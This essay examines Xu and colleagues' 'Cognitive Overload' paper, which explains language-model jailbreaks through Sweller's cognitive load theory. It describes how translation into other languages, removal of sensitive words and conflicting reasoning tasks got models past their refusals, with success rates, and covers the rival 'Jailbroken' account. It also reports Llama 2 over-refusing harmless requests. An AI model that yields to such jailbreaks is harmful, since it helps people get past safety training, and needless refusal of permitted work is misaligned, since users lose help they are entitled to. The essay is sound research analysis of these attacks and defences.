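# Nan Xu's use of cognitive load theory to explain safety failures in language models

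## Cognitive load theory and what Xu's paper took from it

Language models sometimes answer harmful requests that their developers trained them to decline. In *Cognitive Overload*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation based on the psychology of learning. They argued that a demanding enough prompt overloads the model, much as a badly designed lesson overloads a student, and the model then fails to refuse as trained. Nan Xu, the lead author, was then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California. Her five co-authors, including Muhao Chen, one of her thesis advisers, worked there and at three other American universities. Xu defended her thesis in June 2025 and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

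A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A chatbot such as ChatGPT builds its answers by making that prediction repeatedly. Because a model can continue dangerous text as readily as any other kind, developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer the kind of request it was trained to refuse.

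Xu and her co-authors tried three kinds of jailbreak: requests in languages other than English, requests with the sensitive words softened, and requests to reason backwards from an outcome to its cause. They treat all three as forms of cognitive overload, an idea from research on why students can work hard at a problem and learn little from it.

### Sweller's theory

In *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory* (2023), John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, traces the theory to a puzzle experiment he and his colleagues ran in the early 1980s. They asked university students to turn a starting number into a goal number using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two operations, starting with multiplication. The students solved most of the problems without much difficulty, but very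 few noticed the rule.

Sweller's explanation rests on working memory, the small store in which people hold and use information for a few seconds. Classic estimates of its capacity range from about four items to about seven, while long-term memory has no known limit. A student searching for the next move in the puzzle uses means-ends analysis, which requires keeping in mind the current number, the goal, and the moves that might narrow the gap between them. Sweller (1988) argued in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* that this search uses up capacity the student needs to acquire schemas, the organized knowledge that separates experts from novices. A student can therefore reach the goal while learning almost nothing.

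Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, and cognitive overload is more load than working memory can handle. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself. It depends on how many pieces of information the learner has to consider together, which Sweller calls element interactivity. A long vocabulary list may take weeks to learn, but its intrinsic load is low because each word can be learned separately. An equation is short, but its intrinsic load is higher because a change to one part affects all the rest. Extraneous load comes from how someone presents the task.

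One of Sweller's own examples, the equation (a + b)/c = d, shows the difference. A pupil has to solve it for a, and the textbook sets out the solution like this:

(a + b)/c = d  
a + b = cd  
a = cd − b

To follow it, the pupil compares each line with the one above. Suppose instead that the textbook prints the equation on one page and explains the solution in a paragraph on the back, without symbols, referring to "the third letter" and "the operation opposite to the one in the upper expression". The algebra and the intrinsic load are the same, but the pupil must now hold the equation in memory while decoding the paragraph, which adds extraneous load. Load also depends on the learner. An adult fluent in algebra would find the second version only irritating, because they can recall the whole equation from long-term memory as a single familiar item.

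Older accounts add a third kind, germane load, the working memory resources used for learning itself. Sweller no longer counts it as a separate source of load. He writes that he and his colleagues introduced it because it seemed plausible, but that no experimental effect has since been found that requires it as an explanation.

### Measuring load, and the dispute over it

Sweller (2018) writes in *Measuring cognitive load* that during the 1980s, the theory's first decade, load was "an assumed rather than a measured construct". Researchers predicted that one lesson design would teach better than another, ran a randomized trial, and attributed the result to load if the prediction was correct. In the early 1990s, Fred Paas introduced a rating scale on which learners report how much mental effort a task took, and it remains the most popular measure. The main alternative is to give learners a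 second task during the lesson, such as watching for a change of color on the screen. Slower or less accurate reactions indicate that the lesson is taking up more of the learner's capacity.

Critics within educational psychology have complained that many studies use neither method and infer load from test scores. When pupils do badly, these studies conclude that the load was too high, so they use the poor scores as evidence for what supposedly caused them. The concept of germane load made this worse, because researchers could call a high load germane when pupils did well and extraneous when they did badly, and no result could count against the theory. The direct measures are also limited, because they can show that one lesson is more taxing than another but not when load exceeds capacity, which is the point at which the theory says learning suffers.

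Sweller responds to criticism about measurement by noting that designs meant to reduce load have repeatedly lowered ratings on the Paas scale and raised test scores. He also argues that failed predictions improved the theory. In algebra, for example, students learned more from studying worked solutions than from solving problems unaided, but for years he and his colleagues could not get the same result in geometry or physics. They eventually blamed the layout of geometry textbooks, which print the reasoning underneath the diagram, so pupils have to keep switching between the two. When the researchers moved the reasoning into the diagram, the advantage of worked solutions returned.

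The reply seems fair in that case, since the revised theory made a new prediction that could have failed. It is less reassuring in general, because Sweller accepts that nobody can measure element interactivity accurately, as it depends on what each learner already has in long-term memory. So a researcher with a disappointing result can always suppose that the material was easier for these learners than it looked.

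### From students to language models

Xu and colleagues state their analogy in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. People have a limited working memory.
2. When load exceeds that limit, their learning and reasoning suffer.
3. Language models increasingly resemble people in how they think and reason.
4. A complex enough prompt can therefore overload a model.
5. In an overloaded model the safety check fails, and the model answers the harmful request.

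The paper cites Sweller and later work in his tradition for its claims about people. It addresses the resemblance between people and models in only one subordinate clause, which mentions the "ever-growing capability" of models to align with humans in thinking and reasoning. Elsewhere, the introduction mentions human-level performance on programming and school mathematics, but similar scores are weak evidence of similar limits. A pocket calculator, for example, does sums at least as well as a person without a person's difficulty in keeping the digits in mind.

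A prompt can overload a model only if the model has some limited capacity to exceed. For people, Xu's paper describes working memory capacity as the amount of information that working memory can process at any given time. It names no corresponding quantity in a model, and it does not measure load separately from the failures that load is meant to explain. The old complaint against Sweller's theory applies with more force here, because overload cannot explain a model's failure to refuse if that failure is the only sign of overload.

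The argument depends most on its last step, which Xu and colleagues support least. They write of overload "for safety check", which suggests a process that runs alongside the answering, draws on the same capacity and fails first. They need it to fail first because if overload damaged everything equally, the model would give a muddled answer to a harmful request, which is not much of a danger. Sweller's puzzle experiment is a better precedent for this than anything they quote from him. The students completed the task but lost something else that needed spare capacity.

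Sweller's ideas lost their connection to learning, though, when the paper applied them to language models. A model that answers a prompt is not learning in Sweller's sense, because its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. The paper extends the comparison with teaching to remedies, likening sample refusals in the prompt to the worked examples that teachers give novices. But refusing involves restraint, or perhaps checking, and Sweller's theory explains little about either.

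### Load, restraint and false claims in people

Other psychologists have directly studied how load affects restraint and checking, in experiments that Xu and her co-authors do not cite. They usually give people a side task and observe how it affects their judgments.

The closest match to an overload account of refusal may be an experiment on belief. *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) proposed that people believe a statement as they understand it, and can reject it only afterwards, with further effort. Participants acted as trial judges and read crime reports in which red type marked certain statements as false. Half of them also had to search for a digit while they read the false statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI, reports the results in the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*. Distracted participants recommended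 an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Undistracted participants recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively. On an overload account, a model would likewise still understand a request but fail to check it.

Later work has cast doubt on the result. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found that people were bad at discounting claims they knew to be false, but that being busy did not make them detectably worse. They adapted the experiment for audio in French, with one speaker reading the true statements and another the false ones. They told participants which speaker to disbelieve, and half of the 74 people in the analysis also had to count forms of the verb *avoir* as they listened. Both groups judged the offender more harshly when the false statements made the crime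 sound worse, by 0.48 standard deviations with the counting task and 0.57 without it, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A second experiment, on screen and almost identical to the original, also found the bias with or without load.

Research on load and self-control has also had mixed results. In *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022) cite experiments in which load made people more impulsive, including one by Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999), and others in which it did not. Their own study repeated a well-known experiment by Deck and Jahedi, using the original software and instructions and a preregistered plan. The 198 participants in the analysis had to remember either one digit or eight while they made choices about money. Remembering eight digits reduced correct answers to multiplication problems from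 74 to 59 percent, but it had no significant effect on overall risk-taking or on whether people preferred a smaller sum sooner to a larger one later. In *Learning From (Failed) Replications*, Kessler and Meier report that they could not reproduce their own finding of a large effect of load on charitable giving using the same protocol.

Load affects restraint in some studies but not in others, and it does not always impair even mental arithmetic. Deck and Jahedi found that load hurt multiplication but not addition, and an earlier study by Benjamin and colleagues found no effect on arithmetic at all. Ball and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed partly because people under load choose where to spend their effort, and different groups may choose differently. If so, a shared and limited capacity does not by itself determine which task suffers. Someone who explains a failed refusal by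 overload still has to explain why the model's capacity went to the answer and not to the safety check.

### Working memory and the context window

A language model can handle only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit, called its context window, covers both the conversation so far and the answer in progress. The window was a few thousand tokens for most of the models in Xu's paper and considerably larger for two newer OpenAI models. Most of the harmful requests were a sentence long, so they took up only a small part of even the smallest window.

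Within the window, a model uses attention, the operation by which it weighs earlier parts of its input when it computes the next word. In the standard design the model gives every token so far a score s for its relevance to the current step, and turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

It then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. It does this many times in parallel at each layer of the network. The first word of the prompt is as available at the end of the answer as at the beginning, whereas a person listening to a long sentence has to hold the start of it in mind or lose it.

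Sweller's theory allows for this difference. Sweller reports that long, complex speech can overwhelm listeners who cope well with the same words in writing, because readers can go back. A model can also go back to any part of its prompt, so it should avoid whatever part of the load comes from having to remember. But information can be hard to use even when it is all in view, as it was for the geometry pupils who struggled to relate the diagram to the text. A model's attention is also limited in one sense, because the attention weights add up to one, so within a single attention operation, more weight on one part of the prompt means less on the rest. This is not obviously the same as the human limit, since a model runs many such operations in parallel, and one can attend to the harmful words while another attends to the puzzle around them. Experiments are needed to show whether models nonetheless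 behave as if they had a small working memory.

### Three readings of the analogy

How much this matters depends on how one interprets the analogy. It could be just a source of ideas for tests. Cognitive load theory prompted Xu and her co-authors to look for failures among prompts that make a model do extra work, and if they found failures there, the theory was useful, even if nothing inside the model resembles overload.

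It could also be a claim that the task and the safety check share a limited resource, which need not work like human memory. The phrase about overload "for safety check" seems to have this meaning. If the claim is right, the harder a harmless part of the prompt is, the weaker refusal should be, even when the harmful request stays in plain and familiar words. To test this, a researcher would need a measure of load that does not depend on whether the model refused.

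The most ambitious reading is that people and models fail through the same mechanism. Xu and her co-authors never quite assert this, though they do write of attacking the "cognitive architecture" of language models, a term Sweller uses for the arrangement of human memory. Evidence for a shared mechanism would have to show that models and people have specific features in common, such as a capacity of a few items or a lighter load when the material is familiar. Successful jailbreaks alone would not be enough, because a complicated prompt might stop a model from refusing for reasons that have no counterpart in people.

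## What the original experiments found, and whether overload explains it

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models from 2023: the March version of OpenAI's ChatGPT and ten downloadable models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM, Guanaco and MPT families. Each family except MPT came in two sizes, with about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. ChatGPT and Llama 2 had received extensive safety training from their developers. Xu and colleagues class Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco as having had none, although Vicuna still refused nearly all of the larger set of harmful requests in plain English.

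That larger set, AdvBench, has 520 instructions on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. The other, MasterKey, has 55 questions on topics that chatbot providers prohibit. The researchers compared the original requests with their three kinds of jailbreak:

- **Other languages.** They translated the requests into as many as 52 languages, or switched languages between a harmless opening question and the harmful one.
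- **Indirect wording.** They reworded the requests, either plainly or in ways that removed the sensitive words.
- **A conflicting task.** They turned the request into a reasoning exercise that a model cannot complete if it refuses.

A jailbreak counted as a success if the answer contained none of 28 listed phrases, mostly apologies and statements of inability. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the jailbreak succeeded.

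### The results, and how far they have aged

The conflicting task produced the largest change in ChatGPT, whose success rate on AdvBench went from 0 to 88.3 percent. Llama-2-7B barely moved, while its larger sibling went from 0.2 to 43.5 percent. The table gives the AdvBench rates for the nine models that the paper reports, and the change that the conflicting task made on each set of requests, in percentage points:

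| Model | AdvBench, original (%) | AdvBench, conflicting task (%) | Change on AdvBench (points) | Change on MasterKey (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.0 | 88.3 | +88.3 | +53.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.8 | 68.1 | +67.3 | +28.9 |
| Guanaco-13B | 13.8 | 68.3 | +54.5 | +8.9 |
| Guanaco-7B | 33.3 | 83.8 | +50.5 | +15.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.1 | 50.2 | +47.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2 | 43.5 | +43.3 | +31.1 |
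| MPT-7B-chat | 5.4 | 45.2 | +39.8 | +13.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 5.0 | +5.0 | 0.0 |
| MPT-7B-instruct | 93.1 | 93.8 | +0.7 | −6.7 |

Indirect wording had a smaller effect on ChatGPT. Rewording prompts alone did not generally raise the attack success rate, but removing the sensitive words raised it to 32.3 percent for ChatGPT and 21.0 percent for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench.

In the language tests, Xu and colleagues ranked languages by how much their word order differs from that of English. They chose this over ranking by the amount of available text because GPT-4 had scored better on a translated exam in Indonesian and Greek than in Mandarin and Japanese, even though far more text is available in the latter two. Attacks on ChatGPT, Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT succeeded more often in languages further from English. The success rate was high for WizardLM in every language except English, and low for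 Llama 2 in all languages.

Xu and colleagues published their paper at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. The only newer models they tried were two that OpenAI released in November 2023, and they tested those only in the language condition. Both still answered harmful requests in Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada. No published study appears to have repeated the three conditions on models from 2025 or 2026.

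Newer evidence on languages is mixed. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4 and 99.5 percent of the requests in every mixture, while Mistral Small 4 refused between 73.7 and 88.4 percent. Refusal rates can be much lower in less widely supported languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, records rates of about 90 percent in English and between 35 and 55 percent in four of those languages. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, found a smaller gap. Human annotators judged the answers of two open models in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, and safety in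 every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English level. The three studies used different models and requests, so they do not give a single figure for how much of the weakness remains.

### What counted as a success

Xu and colleagues concede that their scoring can overstate success. It counts an off-topic answer as a success, and also a refusal in words that are not on the list. They did not assess the quality of the answers. They considered having a trained classifier or another language model judge the answers, but decided that this would introduce its own errors. The scoring can also understate success, since the list includes words such as "illegal" that may well appear in an answer that complies.

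Checking only for missing refusal phrases can greatly overcount successes when requests are translated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and gave them to three small models. By that check, 96.0 percent of the attempts succeeded. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, 2.7 percent did. The researchers also read the 50 answers from Vicuna that one of their scoring methods had picked out, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The true rate in Xu's experiment may be far from 2.7 percent, because Xu's paper used more common languages and Nguyen and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of its four translations succeeded. But it could still be well below the published rate, especially in the languages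 the models handled worst.

The conflicting task may have a similar problem. A model can explain the outcome described in the prompt without giving anyone useful help with a crime, and the scoring would count that as a success. Removing sensitive words raises a different doubt, because a request may no longer ask for anything harmful once its most harmful word is replaced with a neutral or positive one. Xu and colleagues say the rewritten requests kept similar meanings, but they report no measurement of this.

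They made one further check, scoring ChatGPT's answers in the language condition with two models trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores were about as low as those for AdvBench's own samples of harmful answers. But a low score can mean that an answer is either harmful or unhelpful, so a garbled answer might score badly too.

Low success rates can also be misleading. Llama 2 looked robust in every language, but Xu and colleagues attributed part of this to excessive caution. They asked the models to translate harmless questions into French, some with a sensitive phrase inserted. The Llama 2 models refused far more often than the others, even when the question contained no such phrase. A model that refuses this often will also refuse many harmful requests, whether or not it recognizes the harm.

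### The rival account

Four months before Xu's paper appeared, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two other reasons why safety training fails. Neither requires the model to have a limited capacity that a prompt can exhaust.

Wei and colleagues call the first failure mode "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If refusing would mean breaking an instruction that looks harmless, the model may follow the instruction. They tested this by adding rules about the form of the answer, which ruled out the usual ways of refusing. GPT-4 then gave on-topic answers to 25 percent of 32 harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the rules so that they no longer discouraged refusal, the figure fell to zero.

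The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from huge and varied text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It can therefore understand harmful requests in some forms that it hasn't learned to refuse. Two of Wei and colleagues' examples, translation and replacing sensitive words with synonyms, are close to two of Xu's three conditions.

The remaining condition matches competing objectives. Xu and colleagues use the same phrase when they ask whether competing objectives "create cognitive overload for safety check". On their view, the conflict causes overload, which causes the failure, whereas Wei and colleagues attribute the failure directly to the conflict. Adding overload to the explanation is useful only if it predicts something that the conflict alone does not.

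### Testing both accounts on the data

Language switching gives the clearest test. If handling two languages overloads a model, it should refuse fewer harmful requests whichever language comes first. In most cases, refusal did not drop when a harmless question in another language came before a harmful one in English. When a harmless English question came before a harmful one in another language, attacks succeeded more often the further that language was from English, much as they had without any switching. The language of the harmful request mattered more than the switch, as mismatched generalization predicts.

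One result fits the overload explanation better. For Vicuna, Guanaco and the larger WizardLM, a harmful request in a language other than English succeeded more often after an English exchange than on its own. Switching languages may have added load, but the prompt also gained an earlier question and a Wikipedia passage as its answer. The paper describes no comparison in which both questions were in the same foreign language, so the effect could come from either the switch or the longer conversation.

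In a later experiment, Zhou and colleagues separated the parts of a request more finely. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusal fell by 8.3 percentage points when the harmful content was in Chinese and by 6.7 when it was in Spanish. They detected no effect from translating the instruction, such as a phrase asking the model to write something. This again suggests that which words are in the unfamiliar language matters more than the mixing of languages. However, the harmful content was usually longer than the instruction, so translating it also put more foreign text into the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues did not test what caused the drop in refusals.

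It is harder to tell why attacks succeeded more often in languages more distant from English. Overload would produce this pattern, and distance is the closest thing in Xu's paper to a measure of load that does not depend on refusal. But safety training may also have covered the more distant languages least. The models probably write worse in those languages too, which would produce more off-topic answers and inflate the measured success rate.

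Evidence from inside newer models favors a gap in training. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three open models in 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests averaged 87.9 percent in languages with plenty of text online and 43.9 percent in those with very little, while refusal of harmless requests stayed low. They derived a numerical score for harmfulness by comparing the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in the languages with plenty of text. The score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in most of the other languages, but harmful requests scored lower there and so were less likely to reach the range associated with refusal. Artificially raising the score restored many of the missing refusals.

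Aziz and colleagues did not measure load, so load could still have lowered the score. But their intervention left the prompt as difficult as before. Its effect is easier to explain if the models recognized harm in these languages but had learned to act on it mainly in others.

The results on indirect wording also fit mismatched generalization better than overload. Plain rewording gives a model a new sentence to interpret, but it did not generally weaken refusal, whereas removing the sensitive words did. Xu and colleagues infer that some models detect harmful requests mainly from surface features of the words. They still call the result overload because, they argue, the model has to work out a concealed meaning. But a check that looks for certain words will fail when those words are missing, however much spare capacity the model has.

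For Llama-2-7B, removing sensitive words raised the attack success rate to 21.0 percent, while the conflicting task, which looks far more demanding, raised it only to 5.0 percent. For Llama-2-13B the order was reversed, with 18.1 percent for removing sensitive words and 43.5 percent for the conflicting task. Without a separate measure of load, nobody can tell which prompt put more load on either model. The paper also does not report how well the models did the reasoning.

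The conflicting task was both difficult and at odds with refusing, so the results cannot show which property mattered. An equally hard puzzle that left the model free to refuse the harmful part would have helped separate the two, but the paper did not include one.

Comparing smaller and larger models gives a rough test of whether limited capacity explains the failures. Xu and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is inferred from their published figures. If larger models had more spare capacity, the conflicting task should have reduced their refusals less. On AdvBench, it reduced them more in all three model families tested at both sizes. Attack success rose by 5.0 points in the smaller Llama 2 and 43.3 in the larger, by 47.1 and 67.3 in Vicuna, and by 50.5 and 54.5 in Guanaco.

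This counts only weakly against a simple version of overload. Parameter count doesn't measure working memory, and nobody has shown that a 13B model has more of it than a 7B one. The Guanaco result is also fragile, because the smaller model refused fewer requests to begin with and lost a larger share of its refusals than the larger one (76 against 63 percent). Guanaco-7B's success rate also rose more than the larger model's on MasterKey.

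Wei and colleagues can explain cases in which the larger model does worse: a more capable model can follow instructions that a weaker one cannot. In their tests, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in a text encoding, while GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34 percent of them.

However, overload might explain one of their results just as well. When they surrounded a harmful request with many unrelated ones, GPT-4 answered it 44 percent of the time. They attribute this to safety training that never covered such prompts, but a psychologist might also use a long string of distracting tasks to load someone's memory. Their explanation, mismatched generalization, has some of the flexibility that critics complain of in cognitive load theory. Outsiders rarely know what a company's safety training covered, so after a failure they can easily suppose that the training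 missed that kind of prompt.

### Defences modelled on managing load

Xu and colleagues tried two defences and likened each to a way of managing cognitive load in people. The first added sample refusals to the prompt, which they compared to worked examples. The second added a warning about hidden harm, which they compared to closing one's eyes to shut out distractions.

Sample refusals cut the conflicting task's success rate against ChatGPT on AdvBench from 88.3 percent to 46.5 percent with one example and 42.6 percent with two. They cut the rate against Llama-2-13B from 43.5 percent to zero. The rate against Vicuna-7B hardly changed with one example (from 50.2 to 51.2 percent) but fell to 35.5 percent with two. The cautionary instruction was less reliable. It reduced the rate against ChatGPT to 61.7 percent but raised it for four of the seven models tested, including Vicuna-7B, where it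 reached 74.1 percent.

The comparison with worked examples is loose. A worked example in algebra shows the pupil how to solve the problem without having to search for a method. A sample refusal doesn't make the reasoning task easier, and it adds text for the model to process. It does show the model that refusing is the expected response, which should help if the failures come from a conflict between following instructions and being safe. Part of the improvement may also come from the scoring. The samples contained stock apologies from the list of refusal phrases, so refusals that copied their style were easier to recognize. The paper also does not report whether the examples made the models refuse more harmless requests, which matters for a model as cautious as Llama 2.

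Neither account predicted that the cautionary instruction would make Vicuna less safe. The extra instruction might have overloaded Vicuna, but ChatGPT had to process an extra instruction too, and its attack success rate fell. If competing objectives were the cause, a reminder about safety should have made refusal more likely. The paper's sample instruction also tells the model to give helpful and honest answers, and a model without much safety training may have responded mainly to that part. Sample refusals also backfired in some cases. When sensitive words were removed from the requests, adding one sample refusal raised the attack success rate on Guanaco-7B from 47.9 to 88.8 percent.

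The accounts lead to different advice. If overload is the cause, a developer should reduce the load on the model before it decides whether to answer, for instance by having it restate the request simply or by separating the safety check from the task. Restating a request in plain English would also help on Wei and colleagues' account, because safety training covered requests in that form. The predictions differ when the simpler version stays in a language that safety training neglected. Simplifying should still help an overloaded model, but it should do little for one that never learned to refuse in that language.

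For competing objectives, Wei and colleagues suggest including human values from the first stage of training, so that safety is not added later in conflict with what the model has already learned. For mismatched generalization, they argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot process a language will miss harmful requests in it, even if the model has spare capacity. They also expect that making models larger will not by itself solve either problem, because safety training must cover each new ability.

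## Later tests of load and working memory in language models

Xu and colleagues never measured load separately from the refusals it was supposed to weaken. Later researchers have, mostly with tasks unrelated to harmful requests. Their work shows fairly clearly that models do worse under load and gives a better idea of why, but much less of it deals with refusal.

### Load with the problem held fixed

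Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark that keeps a reasoning problem the same and changes only its presentation. Sweller calls the load that comes from presentation extraneous load. The benchmark has three families of problems: arithmetic word problems, chains of statements in which one thing turns into another, and analogies that follow a hidden rule. In each family they varied five features of the presentation, with 200 base problems for each feature. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

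A typical arithmetic problem gives Julia 195 scones, has her share 5 packs of 7, get 23 back and lose 5, and asks how many she has now. The table shows how the average accuracy of the five models changed on problems of this kind:

| Change in presentation | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Second task: remember three words | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| Second task: multiply two numbers | 88.3 | 85.1 |
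| Second task: count a common word | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| One name replaced by an indirect reference | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| Surrounding problems made more similar | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| 49 irrelevant problems added | 89.3 | 75.3 |
| Statements scrambled within each problem | 89.5 | 76.3 |
| Statements scrambled across problems | 89.5 | 55.1 |

Scrambling the statements produces the largest drop and the one that is easiest to interpret. Both versions contain the same statements, so neither length nor vocabulary can explain the drop, and numbered labels still show where each statement belongs. Remembering three words has little apparent effect on the average score, because Llama3.1-8B's improvement from 58.5 to 73.0 percent offsets losses of between 1 and 6 points in the other four models. Small losses are unsurprising, because the three words stay in the prompt.

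Larger models are affected too. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, to find clauses in excerpts from contracts. When the prompt contained 50 excerpts instead of only the right one, the score for overlap with the correct passage fell from 68.5 to 40.8 for GPT-5 and from 78.0 to 53.6 for Claude. The prompts with 50 excerpts were also much longer. When every prompt contained five excerpts, adding questions about the other excerpts lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points and Claude's by about 8.

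These results support the first half of the overload explanation, that a demanding prompt can make a model perform worse. But the benchmark measures reasoning accuracy, not refusal, so it cannot show whether the safety check fails first.

### A measure of load inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also devised a load score that can be computed before the model writes anything. As the model reads a prompt, they record 30 statistics about its internal activity, including how strong and concentrated it is and how much it changes from layer to layer. A small neural network turns these into the score, a number between 0 and 1. They trained the network on pairs of prompts that contained the same problem, one with more load than the other.

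On unseen problems, the score nearly always separated prompts with a second task or scrambled statements from their simpler versions. It worked less well for indirect references, where a randomly chosen high-load prompt scored above a low-load one about 70 percent of the time.

To check that the load score was not just measuring difficulty, the researchers made problems harder without changing their layout. For example, they changed "gives away 63 stickers" to "gives away 7 boxes of 9 stickers each". Accuracy fell by 16.9 percentage points in arithmetic and 56.6 in analogies, but the load score hardly changed. It rose by 6.1 percent of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts in arithmetic and fell by 6.2 percent of that gap in analogies.

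This score does not depend on whether the model refuses, but it does not yet measure a single quantity called load. When Gupta and colleagues left one of the five features out of training and tested the score on it, its average performance fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score still detected added problems almost perfectly, but it detected a second task no better than guessing. They conclude that no single direction in a model's activity captures every kind of load.

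Xu and colleagues attribute three quite different jailbreaks to one cause, but if five ways of complicating a reasoning problem leave different traces, nobody can assume that the jailbreaks work alike. A network trained to separate prompts with a counting task from prompts without one might also be detecting the extra instruction rather than any strain it causes. A version of the score calibrated against losses in accuracy partly answers this concern, because it correctly identified which of two presentations harmed performance more 86.8 percent of the time.

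### Interference, not a full store

Load effects do not show that a model has a small working memory. Psychologists often test working memory with the N-back task, in which people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the stream K, T, R, T, the last letter is a match if N is 2. If N is 3, it is a lure, a letter that appeared recently but not N places earlier. People do worse as N grows, and they are especially likely to mistake lures for matches.

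Models show the same pattern, although every letter stays in their prompt. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Gong measured sensitivity (d′), the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread, where 0 means guessing. Median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at N=1 to 0.91 at N=4 and 0.52 at N=6. At N=2, the typical model answered "match" to 79 percent of lures next to the correct position but only 4 percent of other non-matches.

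Gong compared two explanations for the models' mistakes. One is that attention is spread too widely, so some of its weight falls on neighboring letters and the model reads the wrong one. The other is interference, in which the model finds the right letter but the content of competing letters corrupts the decision. Both predict similar mistakes, so Gong examined the models' internals to distinguish them.

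When the model missed a match, the attention operations that mattered most for the task had usually found the right letter. They pointed elsewhere in 16 percent of misses at N=2, 7 percent at N=3 and 8 percent at N=4. In false alarms on lures, by contrast, attention was on a neighboring letter more than 90 percent of the time, which seems to favor blurred attention as the explanation. Yet the model had computed the information it needed, even though its answer did not reflect it. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could detect that the repeated letter was in the wrong place in 95 percent of those false alarms at N=2 and 86 percent at N=3.

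Gong then tried both interventions. Sharpening attention raised sensitivity by a median of at most 0.05. Removing half of the activity that encoded the identity of competing letters raised it by 0.60, while removing a random portion of the same size had no effect. In the largest model, sensitivity at N=3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its sensitivity at N=2 without intervention.

A simple formula from Gong, in slightly condensed notation, explains the difference:

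d′ = (S + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

Here S is the signal from a true match, and β is the average push from competing letters, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. Under the root, σ_D² is the variation caused by competing letters, and σ_z² is the variation caused by everything else. Removing competing content moves β closer to zero and reduces σ_D², so the numerator rises and the denominator falls. Sharpening one attention operation removes only the unwanted content that operation lets through, and it lets through little if it already attends mostly to the right letter. The formula is a simplification, and it does not explain why removing half of the competing content worked better than removing all of it.

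Gong could recover the letters, and performance improved when the competitors were weakened. If the problem were a full store, some letters would have been lost, and nothing later in the computation could have recovered them. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, had already found that models hold several items in overlapping form and do better when some of the competing content is suppressed. They also trained a two-layer network to do working memory tasks perfectly, so the limit does not come from the basic design of these models. But both studies use simple artificial tasks, and Gong's largest model is small by current standards.

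### Old information and the limits of the comparison

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) found interference in a task closer to everyday use. They gave models a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories and asked for the latest value in each, as a nurse might ask for the latest of many blood pressure readings. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of outdated values. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category, a pattern psychologists call proactive interference. It affects people too, but their accuracy usually levels off, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling toward zero.

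To separate this from the effect of length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent with two categories to below 5 percent with 46. Length cannot explain that drop, but this version varied how much the model had to retrieve, not how many outdated values it saw. Across 30 open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. Telling models to forget the old values hardly helped.

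Wang and Sun describe the limit as a resource that different kinds of load use up, which is close to Xu's idea of a shared capacity. Their results fit that description, but accuracy would also fall smoothly if each extra value only added competing content. Only a study of the model's internals, like Gong's, can distinguish between these explanations.

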